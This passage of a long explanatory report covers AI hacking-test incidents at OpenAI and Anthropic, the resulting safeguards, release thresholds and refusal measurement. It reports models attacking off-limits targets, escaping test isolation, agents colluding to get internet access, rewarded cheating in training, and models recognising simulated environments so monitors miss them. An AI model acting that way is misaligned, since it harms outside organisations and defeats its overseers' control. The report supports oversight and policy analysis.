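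Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring than it did in July, because the model continued the attack in most cases when Anthropic reran it from points in the record.

### Refusals, isolation and persistence

The two companies had relaxed their models' safeguards to different degrees. OpenAI's models had reduced refusals and no classifiers. Anthropic's had no classifiers or live monitoring, but they kept their safety training, including whatever it had taught them about declining requests. That training didn't prevent the incidents. A model trained to refuse criminals may still attack when a tester asks it to. The testers had asked for an attack, and the models misjudged which targets they were allowed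 to attack.

The best evidence that reduced refusals weren't the main cause is an incident on 8 May, when OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete, with links to files it couldn't open. Nobody had asked it to hack anything. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to compromise the package service to get internet access. It failed, but other agents with missing files were soon using the same service to ask one another for help.

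Isolation mattered more, because no outside company would have been harmed if it had held. Anthropic's partner had left a connection open, so the models did not have to break out, whereas OpenAI's agents had to defeat the controls. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions this incident separately from the three the company reported in July.

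In all of these cases, a model kept going when it couldn't complete its task by permitted means. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to one another. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in the longer they worked.

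Training had encouraged this behaviour. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and received a reward for it. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of off-limits infrastructure increased during training that contributed to the research model.

Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 real exercises in which cheating was possible, then putting it in simulated situations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not go nearly as far. The experiment makes rewarded cheating a more convincing explanation for the real break-ins than one based on refusals alone, but it doesn't prove that rewarded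 cheating caused them.

### Would the usual safeguards have prevented it?

On 1 September, two days before it released Astra, OpenAI wrote that its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident". In its technical report, published six days earlier, OpenAI had said only that they would have detected it.

OpenAI bases this on three findings. Its classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. Running the models with the standing instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could cut their tendency to attack off-limits infrastructure by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record OpenAI tested. OpenAI calls the last two findings preliminary.

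It's quite believable that an ordinary customer couldn't have caused this incident by running ExploitGym. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 had made no progress in the benchmark designers' own runs. But those filters would prevent the break-in by blocking the test itself, so they provide little assurance about a task like the spreadsheet, which no filter would have a reason to block at the start. The findings about Codex are more relevant to that kind of task, but they are also more tentative.

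OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an alert would have prevented the break-in only if somebody had then stopped the run. When earlier alerts reached OpenAI's staff on 27 June and 5 July, the tests continued or soon resumed.

Anthropic made a similar claim in July and later published more detailed results. The classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked Anthropic's three main incidents. A check on the actions of its coding product, Claude Code, would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. These safeguards also don't cover every customer. Anthropic gives approved partners a version of Mythos 5 that runs without cyber safeguards, as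 the test version did.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies whose models did the damage. OpenAI had METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, assess its models' behaviour. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate, with wide access to its records and staff.

### Paused training and new rules for tests

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and shut down the research model. It paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. Certain larger runs for future versions of Astra were held back longer, and OpenAI restarted one of the large runs on 28 August. Testing resumed under stricter conditions, with ExploitGym kept offline throughout. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a suspicious run if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

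Anthropic paused its partners' hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. It also suspended some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks. It now uses a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test before the model can carry them out. Outside testers have to keep models offline by default, confirm that each task has a solution and specify which systems the model may attack. Anthropic also wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement like "You do not have internet access" becomes false if somebody has left a connection open.

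These rules address the causes better than restoring refusals would, because testers can't measure a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. But the rules rely on people setting up each test correctly, so the companies also want models that stay within their assignment when the set-up fails.

### A test with forbidden targets

OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack security infrastructure instead of solving its task. It planted the infrastructure in a simulated environment and counted how often the model tried to attack it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra also solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it hadn't just stopped attempting them. OpenAI ran both models without production safeguards.

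Sol's result suggests that the July break-in wasn't due to something unique to the research model. Customers were already using Sol, although with safeguards that this test left out.

Astra's result is a large improvement, but a model that makes no attempts in a test may still make one in other runs. Even 300 runs without an attempt would be statistically compatible with a true rate of about 1%. Companies run hacking tests many thousands of times, and Anthropic's first three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

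Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The company advised reading the results alongside Astra's remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and signs that the model can recognise a test. A model might leave a planted target alone because it suspects a trap. Astra's written reasoning would be less useful than Sol's for detecting this, because it is less likely to include incriminating information. In a broader simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour, a much smaller improvement than the drop from 56% to zero.

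In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully in roughly 30% of cases, but only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. It's unclear in how many of those cases they would have stopped if the targets had been real. The tests are too different to rank these models against Astra.

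OpenAI has since reported a much lower violation rate for GPT-6 Cyber, its specialist security model. According to company figures reported by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026), the model stayed within bounds in 99.93% of test cases without special safety instructions, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The comparison does not include Sol or Astra. With safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber had no violations.

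OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Cyber on an exercise with planted targets, based on the Hugging Face incident. If the test resembled that exercise, the low rate mostly shows that the model learned to avoid a familiar kind of trap. The agents that got into Hugging Face found a route that OpenAI hadn't anticipated.

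## How do test results lead to a risk rating and a release decision?

Before a company releases a model, somebody has to compare the test results with a written threshold, judge how dangerous the model is, and then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI and Anthropic, company leaders make the final decision.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

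A model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations.

A model reaches Critical if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems. The other way to qualify is to devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

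Before OpenAI releases a model rated High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs them during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified what would meet the Critical standard.

OpenAI's staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that a model has or hasn't reached a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a trial conducted by experts. It weighs the evidence as a whole rather than applying a formula. It then reviews a report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high"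 cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was also setting up a Frontier Risk Council of experienced outside cyber defenders to advise it.

The framework also allows for "indicative thresholds", which are test scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. In Astra's system card, OpenAI gives these thresholds for its biology tests. The threshold for a set of virology questions, for instance, is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. OpenAI gives no thresholds for the hacking tests, so outsiders can't tell what result on ExploitBench or Sandbox Bench would have kept Astra at High.

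### Astra's four weeks

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. This was weaker than a rating, because the results were preliminary and testing continued. But OpenAI immediately tightened security as if the rating might follow. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

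OpenAI continued some development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, it wrote that some of Astra's training and testing met the strictest requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

Whether this satisfied OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" depends on how one reads the promise. It lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, and by mid-August OpenAI had written stricter rules and was applying them. But the framework does not specify how complete the standard must be or who checks it. OpenAI has mostly published descriptions of the protections it chose for Astra, which are less useful than a general standard for judging the next model.

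OpenAI had also written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It announced a revision on 18 August, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite of the company's main security document. Two weeks later, OpenAI used the 2025 definitions to rate Astra, the first Critical model it released, even though it had already said the framework was too narrow for the models it was building.

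On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. It cited the benchmark results and the expert-supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system.

The published evidence doesn't quite meet the definition, which requires "many" systems, because it includes only two successful attacks. In Irregular's outside tests, Astra beat no fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited those failures to argue for a High rating, but it chose the stricter one, which is safer than underestimating the risk if the evidence is incomplete.

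When OpenAI announced the rating, it also concluded that Astra was safe enough to release. It had spent August strengthening and testing the safeguards, and had delayed parts of development and the release while it did this. The release on 3 September, two days after the rating, was therefore less sudden than it looks. But outsiders had almost no time to challenge the rating or the safeguards before the launch, and OpenAI published the system card only on launch day.

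On 22 September OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and treated both as High. It gave them the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 models rather than Astra's safeguards.

### Why OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient

OpenAI assessed the safeguards against three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack that disrupts industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

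OpenAI used several layers of protection against malicious users, including trained refusals, automated monitors, action against suspicious accounts and limits on who can get advanced hacking help. It relied mainly on better alignment to guard against unauthorised actions by the model, with monitoring that can stop a task as a second layer.

OpenAI then tried to defeat these protections. Previously reported jailbreaks no longer produced qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. Four private firms also searched for jailbreaks that got past the safeguards and left the model able to do the work. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which layer had blocked an attempt, which an ordinary attacker can't.

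This is reasonable evidence that misuse had become harder. It doesn't show how much risk remained, because OpenAI hasn't published a number for "sufficiently minimize", and its full safeguards report is internal. The firms' result also depends on how long and how hard they searched, since OpenAI did find new jailbreaks in its own searches.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release, judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing them. Its safeguards must still be more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's public case for releasing Astra doesn't rely on this clause.

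### How Anthropic withheld a model without a cyber threshold

In April, by contrast, Anthropic had published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but kept the model from general release. According to the article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first card Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't offering commercially. The article compares the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, and finds that Anthropic's caution may be justified but has "elements of a publicity stunt".

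No cyber threshold appears to have required this decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has four thresholds in the version that took effect on 8 July, and none of them is for hacking. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems that could sabotage important work, and the fourth covers systems that could automate research, especially AI research.

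In February, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, still listed a cyber threshold for Anthropic in a table in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The threshold was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic rewrote its policy 11 days later. Its summaries of the changes made since that rewrite don't list the removal of a cyber threshold, so the policy in force in April presumably had none either.

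On 2 April, five days before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic made a small clarification to the policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that the company remained free to pause development or take similar measures whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. Anthropic used that kind of freedom when it withheld Mythos Preview. The decision shows that a company can act cautiously without a threshold, but Anthropic could also have released the model without exceeding any threshold it had set for hacking.

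The rewrite also changed what Anthropic promises. Earlier versions committed it to keeping the risks of its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI judged that, on balance, admitting this is better than keeping commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

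Hacking still affects Anthropic's ratings indirectly. A security researcher's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's 186-page report has no cyber chapter or cyber rating. But Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", mainly because Mythos 5 carried out unauthorised attacks during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic therefore rates the risk that a model will attack someone on its own initiative, as part of misalignment risk, but not the risk that a criminal will use the model to do so.

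Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the company's risk reports and decide whether the assessment supports its plans for a model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers models that could automate AI research and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. A big improvement in hacking ability doesn't make a review compulsory, but the trust can ask for one at any time.

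Anthropic's scaling policy has no formal cyber threshold, but its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber offence and has a tiered system for evaluating models' abilities. Anthropic published the framework when California's law on advanced AI was about to take effect. The company uses the framework to meet its legal duties and calls the scaling policy voluntary.

### One model, two release decisions

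In April, Anthropic made better safeguards a condition of offering such capable models widely. The later pairs of Fable and Mythos models follow from that condition. Anthropic can now approve a model with strong safeguards for the public and weaker ones for selected organisations, instead of having to choose between releasing it to everyone and withholding it.

The safeguards are therefore part of the release decision, but they can fail after launch. *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator ThreatCluster, says Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for 19 days in June because of a jailbreak. The US Commerce Department had imposed export controls on the model, which returned on 1 July. If that account is right, a government overrode the company's release decision within weeks, even though neither company's framework gives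 governments a role in that decision.

Anthropic then introduced a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It explained the scale, IT Brief New Zealand reported, with the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that helped someone find Log4Shell before it was public would have given attackers a major advantage, but the same help would give them none today because ordinary scanners can find the flaw. The scale therefore rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, so the same answer from a model can become less severe over time.

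### Google, Meta, xAI and Z.ai

Google's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", each of which describes how a model could contribute to severe harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's February table, a model reaches Google's cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold, which is below this level.

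Gemini 4's access rules don't show which of the two levels it has reached. Google decided to give vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without the usual cyber restrictions, which suggests that it thinks the model's hacking ability needs controlling. But Google could restrict a model as a precaution at either level.

Meta defines its thresholds by three outcomes. The first is the automated takeover of a large corporate network that follows best security practice. The second is finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-days in popular, well-protected software before defenders can fix them. The third is widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, which isn't hacking in the usual sense. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Meta's framework calls for releasing models rated moderate risk, withholding those rated high risk, and stopping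 development of those rated critical risk.

xAI relies much more on numbers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares company policies, finds that xAI and the coding company Magic put heavy emphasis on benchmark scores when assessing their models, unlike most developers. A fixed score is easier for outsiders to check than a phrase such as "severe scale". But it goes out of date when the benchmark becomes too easy, as ExploitBench did in less than four months.

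METR lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds. None is Chinese, so the list doesn't include Z.ai, which develops the open-weight GLM models. Z.ai may still test for hacking ability before a release, but it would have less control afterwards, because people can download an open-weight model and run it without any outside classifiers, and the developer can't withdraw their copies. The security researcher who commented on Anthropic's report considers GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5. If that's true, withholding Mythos 5 from the public protects people less than Anthropic's decision suggests.

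### Why the ratings don't line up

The table paraphrases the main published thresholds. Those for Google, Meta and Amazon come from the Frontier Model Forum's report, so they are current as of February 2026.

| Company and level | What the model must be able to do | What the threshold depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | How much of an attack it automates |
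| OpenAI, Critical | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets | Working without human help against strong defences |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | An estimate of the extra harm |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Take over a well-protected company network automatically | The result of the attack |
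| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | How much a person gains |
| Anthropic, scaling policy | No cyber threshold | Not applicable |

Suppose a model helps someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking to find valuable new flaws in office software and automate attacks that exploit them. The model needs that person to guide it, and it fails against hardened systems. It would cross Amazon's threshold but not reach Meta's Cyber 1. At OpenAI, it would fall short of Critical but might count as High. At Google, the result would depend on an estimate of how much harm such users would cause.

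A "high" rating can lead to different decisions at different companies. OpenAI can release a model rated High if it has suitable safeguards, but under Meta's scheme the company should not release a model rated high risk.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies don't agree on what counts as "significant" help to an attacker, or on what security "best practice" is. It also notes that most frameworks focus on people with little skill and generally set no thresholds for expert, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most damage. A model that mainly makes experts faster could therefore be dangerous without reaching some of the thresholds.

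METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a more precise threshold for models that could carry out damaging attacks by themselves, at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. A model reaches the threshold if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Two companies using this threshold could get comparable results if they also agreed on the challenges and test conditions.

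### Do companies just grade themselves?

AI companies largely grade themselves. They write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and they earn money from the release. The decisions on Astra and Mythos Preview show that self-grading can still lead to costly delays, but not what a company would do if it were short of money or a rival were about to overtake it.

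Outside testers help, but the company controls much of their access and time. OpenAI's framework provides for independent testing when the company thinks a model warrants it and testing is "available and feasible". The UK AI Security Institute examined how easily people could monitor Astra, but it had limited time before the release and couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic says the law requires openness that it and some other companies already practised, such as publishing safety policies and system cards. Companies still choose their own thresholds, but the law makes it harder for them to drop a policy quietly.

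The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers testing in more detail. METR based its template mainly on the code, though it warns that the template may not fully comply with it. Under the template, a developer always assesses cyber offence and gives the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model. The developer also gives independent evaluators access to the model's most capable versions, including ones with minimal safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. The public may get only summaries of the reports.

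Under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments, companies are also due to have outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

Anthropic wants stricter rules. In a June 2026 proposal, it discussed a federal regime with catastrophic-risk testing and licensed evaluators. It argued that Congress should override state laws only if it enacts a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the proposal.

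As Anthropic and METR describe them, neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a company to publish its score on any particular hacking test, which configuration it tested, how many targets it tried, how often the model failed or what score would have changed the rating. The White House accord is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to publish anything. OpenAI's framework commits the company to publishing the scope of its tests and its reasons for releasing a model, but allows it to summarise or redact them.

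## What do released models refuse, and how is the refusal enforced?

The public versions of Astra and Fable will review code for security problems and help fix them, but both companies try to stop the models from writing working exploits. The model's trained refusal is only one of several layers that enforce this limit. Astra's best-known refusal score, 91.5%, measures only that layer.

### What an ordinary user can ask for

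The developer in the earlier example, who pastes a shop's password-reset code into a chatbot, can ask whether the code is safe and how to repair it. The developer might also ask for a *proof-of-concept exploit*, which is code that demonstrates that somebody could use a flaw. The Next Web (2026) reported that the released Astra refuses to write these, and in OpenAI's test the model completed only 2.4% of such requests at the ordinary access level. Anthropic also blocks exploit development in Fable, so either model should help the developer repair the code but refuse to write the exploit.

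The table summarises the published limits for people without special approval.

| Request | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code and patching known flaws | Allowed | Allowed |
| Looking for new flaws in source code | Allowed | Restricted when agents do it at scale |
| Proof-of-concept exploits | Blocked | Refused |
| Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) | Blocked | Mostly refused |
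| Openly malicious work, such as extortion | Forbidden to everyone | Forbidden to everyone |

Anthropic gave a detailed account of its limits after Fable 5 returned in July. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- *Prohibited use* helps attackers far more than defenders. It includes ransomware, other malware and sabotage of power or water systems.
- *High-risk dual use* is the daily work of professional testers, such as writing exploits or moving from one compromised machine to the next.
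- *Low-risk dual use* includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find.
- *Benign use* includes secure coding, debugging, log analysis and taking malware apart to see how it works.

Anthropic wanted Fable 5's classifiers to block all prohibited and high-risk requests and allow benign ones. By design, the classifiers also block a large share of low-risk requests, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin." A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers miss fewer dangerous requests but block more harmless ones.

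Anthropic blocks some activities that security teams regularly practise, such as hiding from antivirus software and copying data out of a network, because they are so common in real attacks. Its October page on the *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's vetted-access programme, has a shorter list of activities that are forbidden even to approved users. These include mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic presents these as examples, so it is unclear from the list whether an approved tester can get help with activities such as hiding from antivirus software.

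Anthropic has already loosened its limit on finding vulnerabilities. It wanted Fable 5 to help people find flaws that other widely available models could find, but not the harder ones that those models would miss. This rule is awkward to enforce because a request doesn't show how hard the flaw will be to find, and the set of flaws it allows changes whenever a rival releases a better model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. The public can now use a stronger model for work that Anthropic partly withheld over the summer.

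These rules mostly don't cover fraud. A phishing message that delivers malware counts as prohibited hacking, but Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not flag a scam that involves no malware. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics.

OpenAI describes its limits more briefly, naming two kinds of work that it restricts for users outside its vetted-access programme: using agents to search for vulnerabilities at scale, and developing exploits that chain several steps together. It worries that somebody could combine permissible steps from several sessions or accounts into a harmful operation. A rule about scale is hard to enforce one message at a time, which is partly why OpenAI also looks at the account.

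### OpenAI's layers

The innermost layer is training, in which OpenAI teaches Astra to decline requests its policy disallows and to resist jailbreaks written by automated attackers. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has also added practice tasks in which the model works as an agent, because an agent can do harm through its actions as well as its answers. Some of these tasks are built from records of real use, which makes them more realistic than the older, invented ones.

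While Astra is writing an answer, OpenAI can also monitor the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it works. Classifiers look for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. When they find one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the problem, the system ends the answer. Otherwise, it resumes sending text. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each one. It reserves this monitoring for higher-risk uses.

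Every conversation also goes through a two-tier filter. A fast classifier determines only whether the content concerns cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. If it does, the content goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a model trained to identify which threat, if any, an answer falls under. The reasoner blocks answers that OpenAI's policy classes as high risk. Using two tiers presumably saves money, since most conversations concern neither subject and never need the slower model. The filter can block dual-use help that Astra's training would allow.

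OpenAI can switch on a stricter boundary, which Astra also learned in training, for accounts it considers higher risk. Astra then refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally accept. OpenAI's monitors also consider more context for these users, which should make it harder to split an attack into innocent-looking pieces. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently for two users because of what they did earlier.

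OpenAI's outermost layer of enforcement is action against the account. Repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for vulnerabilities at scale can lead to a deeper automated review and sometimes a human review. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or restrict, suspend or ban the account. Businesses that offer OpenAI's models to their own customers can attach an identifier to each person's requests, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where defenders and attackers do similar things.

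A separate monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and it can stop a task even when the user has asked for nothing forbidden. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the *API*, the connection developers use to build a model into their own software, stops. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance, so the agent can do harm before the monitor intervenes.

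### When Anthropic's models get a flagged request

Anthropic's system works much like OpenAI's until a classifier flags a request. Fable, like Astra, is trained to refuse some requests. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Fable 5 also has a check on the model's activations that passes suspicious traffic to a classifier, which makes the final decision. Anthropic trained its new classifiers on examples of forbidden cyber exchanges and on attacks from its own automated attackers.

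When OpenAI's filter blocks an answer, the user doesn't get it. If Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the user normally gets a response from Opus 4.8 and a notice of the switch, although *Behold Mythos!* notes that Fable 5 can be set to refuse instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests because the classifiers kept sending the work to Opus 4.8.

The fallback makes refusals harder to count. A user whose request goes to Opus 4.8 may get a useful answer, a worse answer than Fable 5 would have given, or a second block. A tester who counted only outright refusals would miss many cases where the safeguards worked. When Anthropic tested the classifiers on hacking tasks before the launch, it set Fable 5 to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 made no progress on any of the tasks. The test included no attempts to get around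 the classifiers. It is good evidence that they detect undisguised hacking, but it doesn't show how much help a customer would have got from Opus 4.8.

Safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's other main public models, block both prohibited and high-risk dual-use requests by default, according to the company's mid-2026 help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Approved defenders can ask to have the block on dual-use work lifted, but prohibited work stays blocked.

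Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. It still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5. The current public model is Fable 5.2. Anthropic says on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that the Fable safeguards "block or limit" performance in risky areas.

Scores on the same page suggest that the safeguards interfere only slightly with other work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. Anthropic lists only the Mythos score for the two cybersecurity benchmarks, so the table doesn't show how much the safeguards reduce Fable's performance on security work.

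Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic can also warn users, slow down or limit their access, or suspend or remove them. The policy states that being blocked doesn't by itself mean that someone has broken the rules, and the safety margin is designed to block some harmless users. Since June, Anthropic has also required customers of its Fable and Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, though it has since made some exceptions.

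### Google and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers cyber misuse and includes a section on mitigations for models in use. The company published the current version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026, according to its page *The Frontier Safety Framework*. ConductAtlas reports that mitigations remained active for Gemini 3.1 Pro even though the model hadn't reached Google's critical cyber level.

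Google's refusal results are difficult to compare with other companies' because Google reports the automated safety tests in its Gemini 3.1 Pro model card as percentage changes from an earlier model. Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was safer than Gemini 3.0 Pro while "keeping unjustified refusals low". Without a starting figure, readers can't tell how often the model refuses anything. The results are also for a model older than Gemini 4.

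xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a test of whether the model will help with serious crimes, including "unlawfully hacking into computer systems". Testers can agree fairly easily on what a model should do with such requests. But a model could refuse every plainly criminal one and still write an exploit for anybody who says they have permission, so the test covers the easier part of the problem. xAI itself concluded only that its measures curtail "a majority of the risk".

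### What 91.5% means

Astra's 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% probably come from the fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts described in OpenAI's system card. OpenAI built the set by using automated attackers to write prompts meant to get forbidden help from its GPT models. It gives these prompts to a model with the outer safeguards removed, then reports the share of prompts for which the model refuses to give unsafe help.

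The choice of prompts strongly affects measured refusal rates. Suppose two models each comply with 10% of a large pool of jailbreak prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the prompts that worked on Model A, Model A will refuse none of them and Model B will refuse 90%. Model B will look far safer only because the tester selected prompts that Model A fails on.

Sol refused more than half the prompts, so OpenAI's set isn't that extreme. But the 32.5-point gap between Astra and Sol presumably comes partly from OpenAI's use of prompts designed to beat earlier models and partly from better training. The two published percentages don't show how much comes from each.

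Half the prompts came from an unfamiliar attacker, which guards against the possibility that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's habits. This does less to address the selection problem, because OpenAI had aimed all the attackers at GPT models that already existed.

OpenAI's other jailbreak test is more demanding. The attacker can hold a conversation with the model and change approach based on its responses. The attacker also gets several attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them, so a model that refuses most individual attempts can still be likely to fail. As an illustration, a model with a 91.5% chance of refusing each of ten independent attempts would refuse all ten only 41% of the time. At 59% per attempt, it would do so about 0.5% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a persistent attacker learns from failures and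 some requests are much harder to disguise than others.

Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from those used in its training. This is more convincing evidence of progress than the jump from 59% to 91.5%, because an adaptive attacker can look for each model's weaknesses.

These figures don't measure how often models refuse in normal use, where most people never send a jailbreak and many of those who ask about security want help that the policy allows. Astra's score of 91.5% is therefore not the share of hacking questions it refuses. The remaining 8.5% is also not the share of attackers who would succeed, because the test leaves out the filters that they would also have to get past. Testers still find jailbreaks that work, and the companies patch them.

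### The model alone and the whole product

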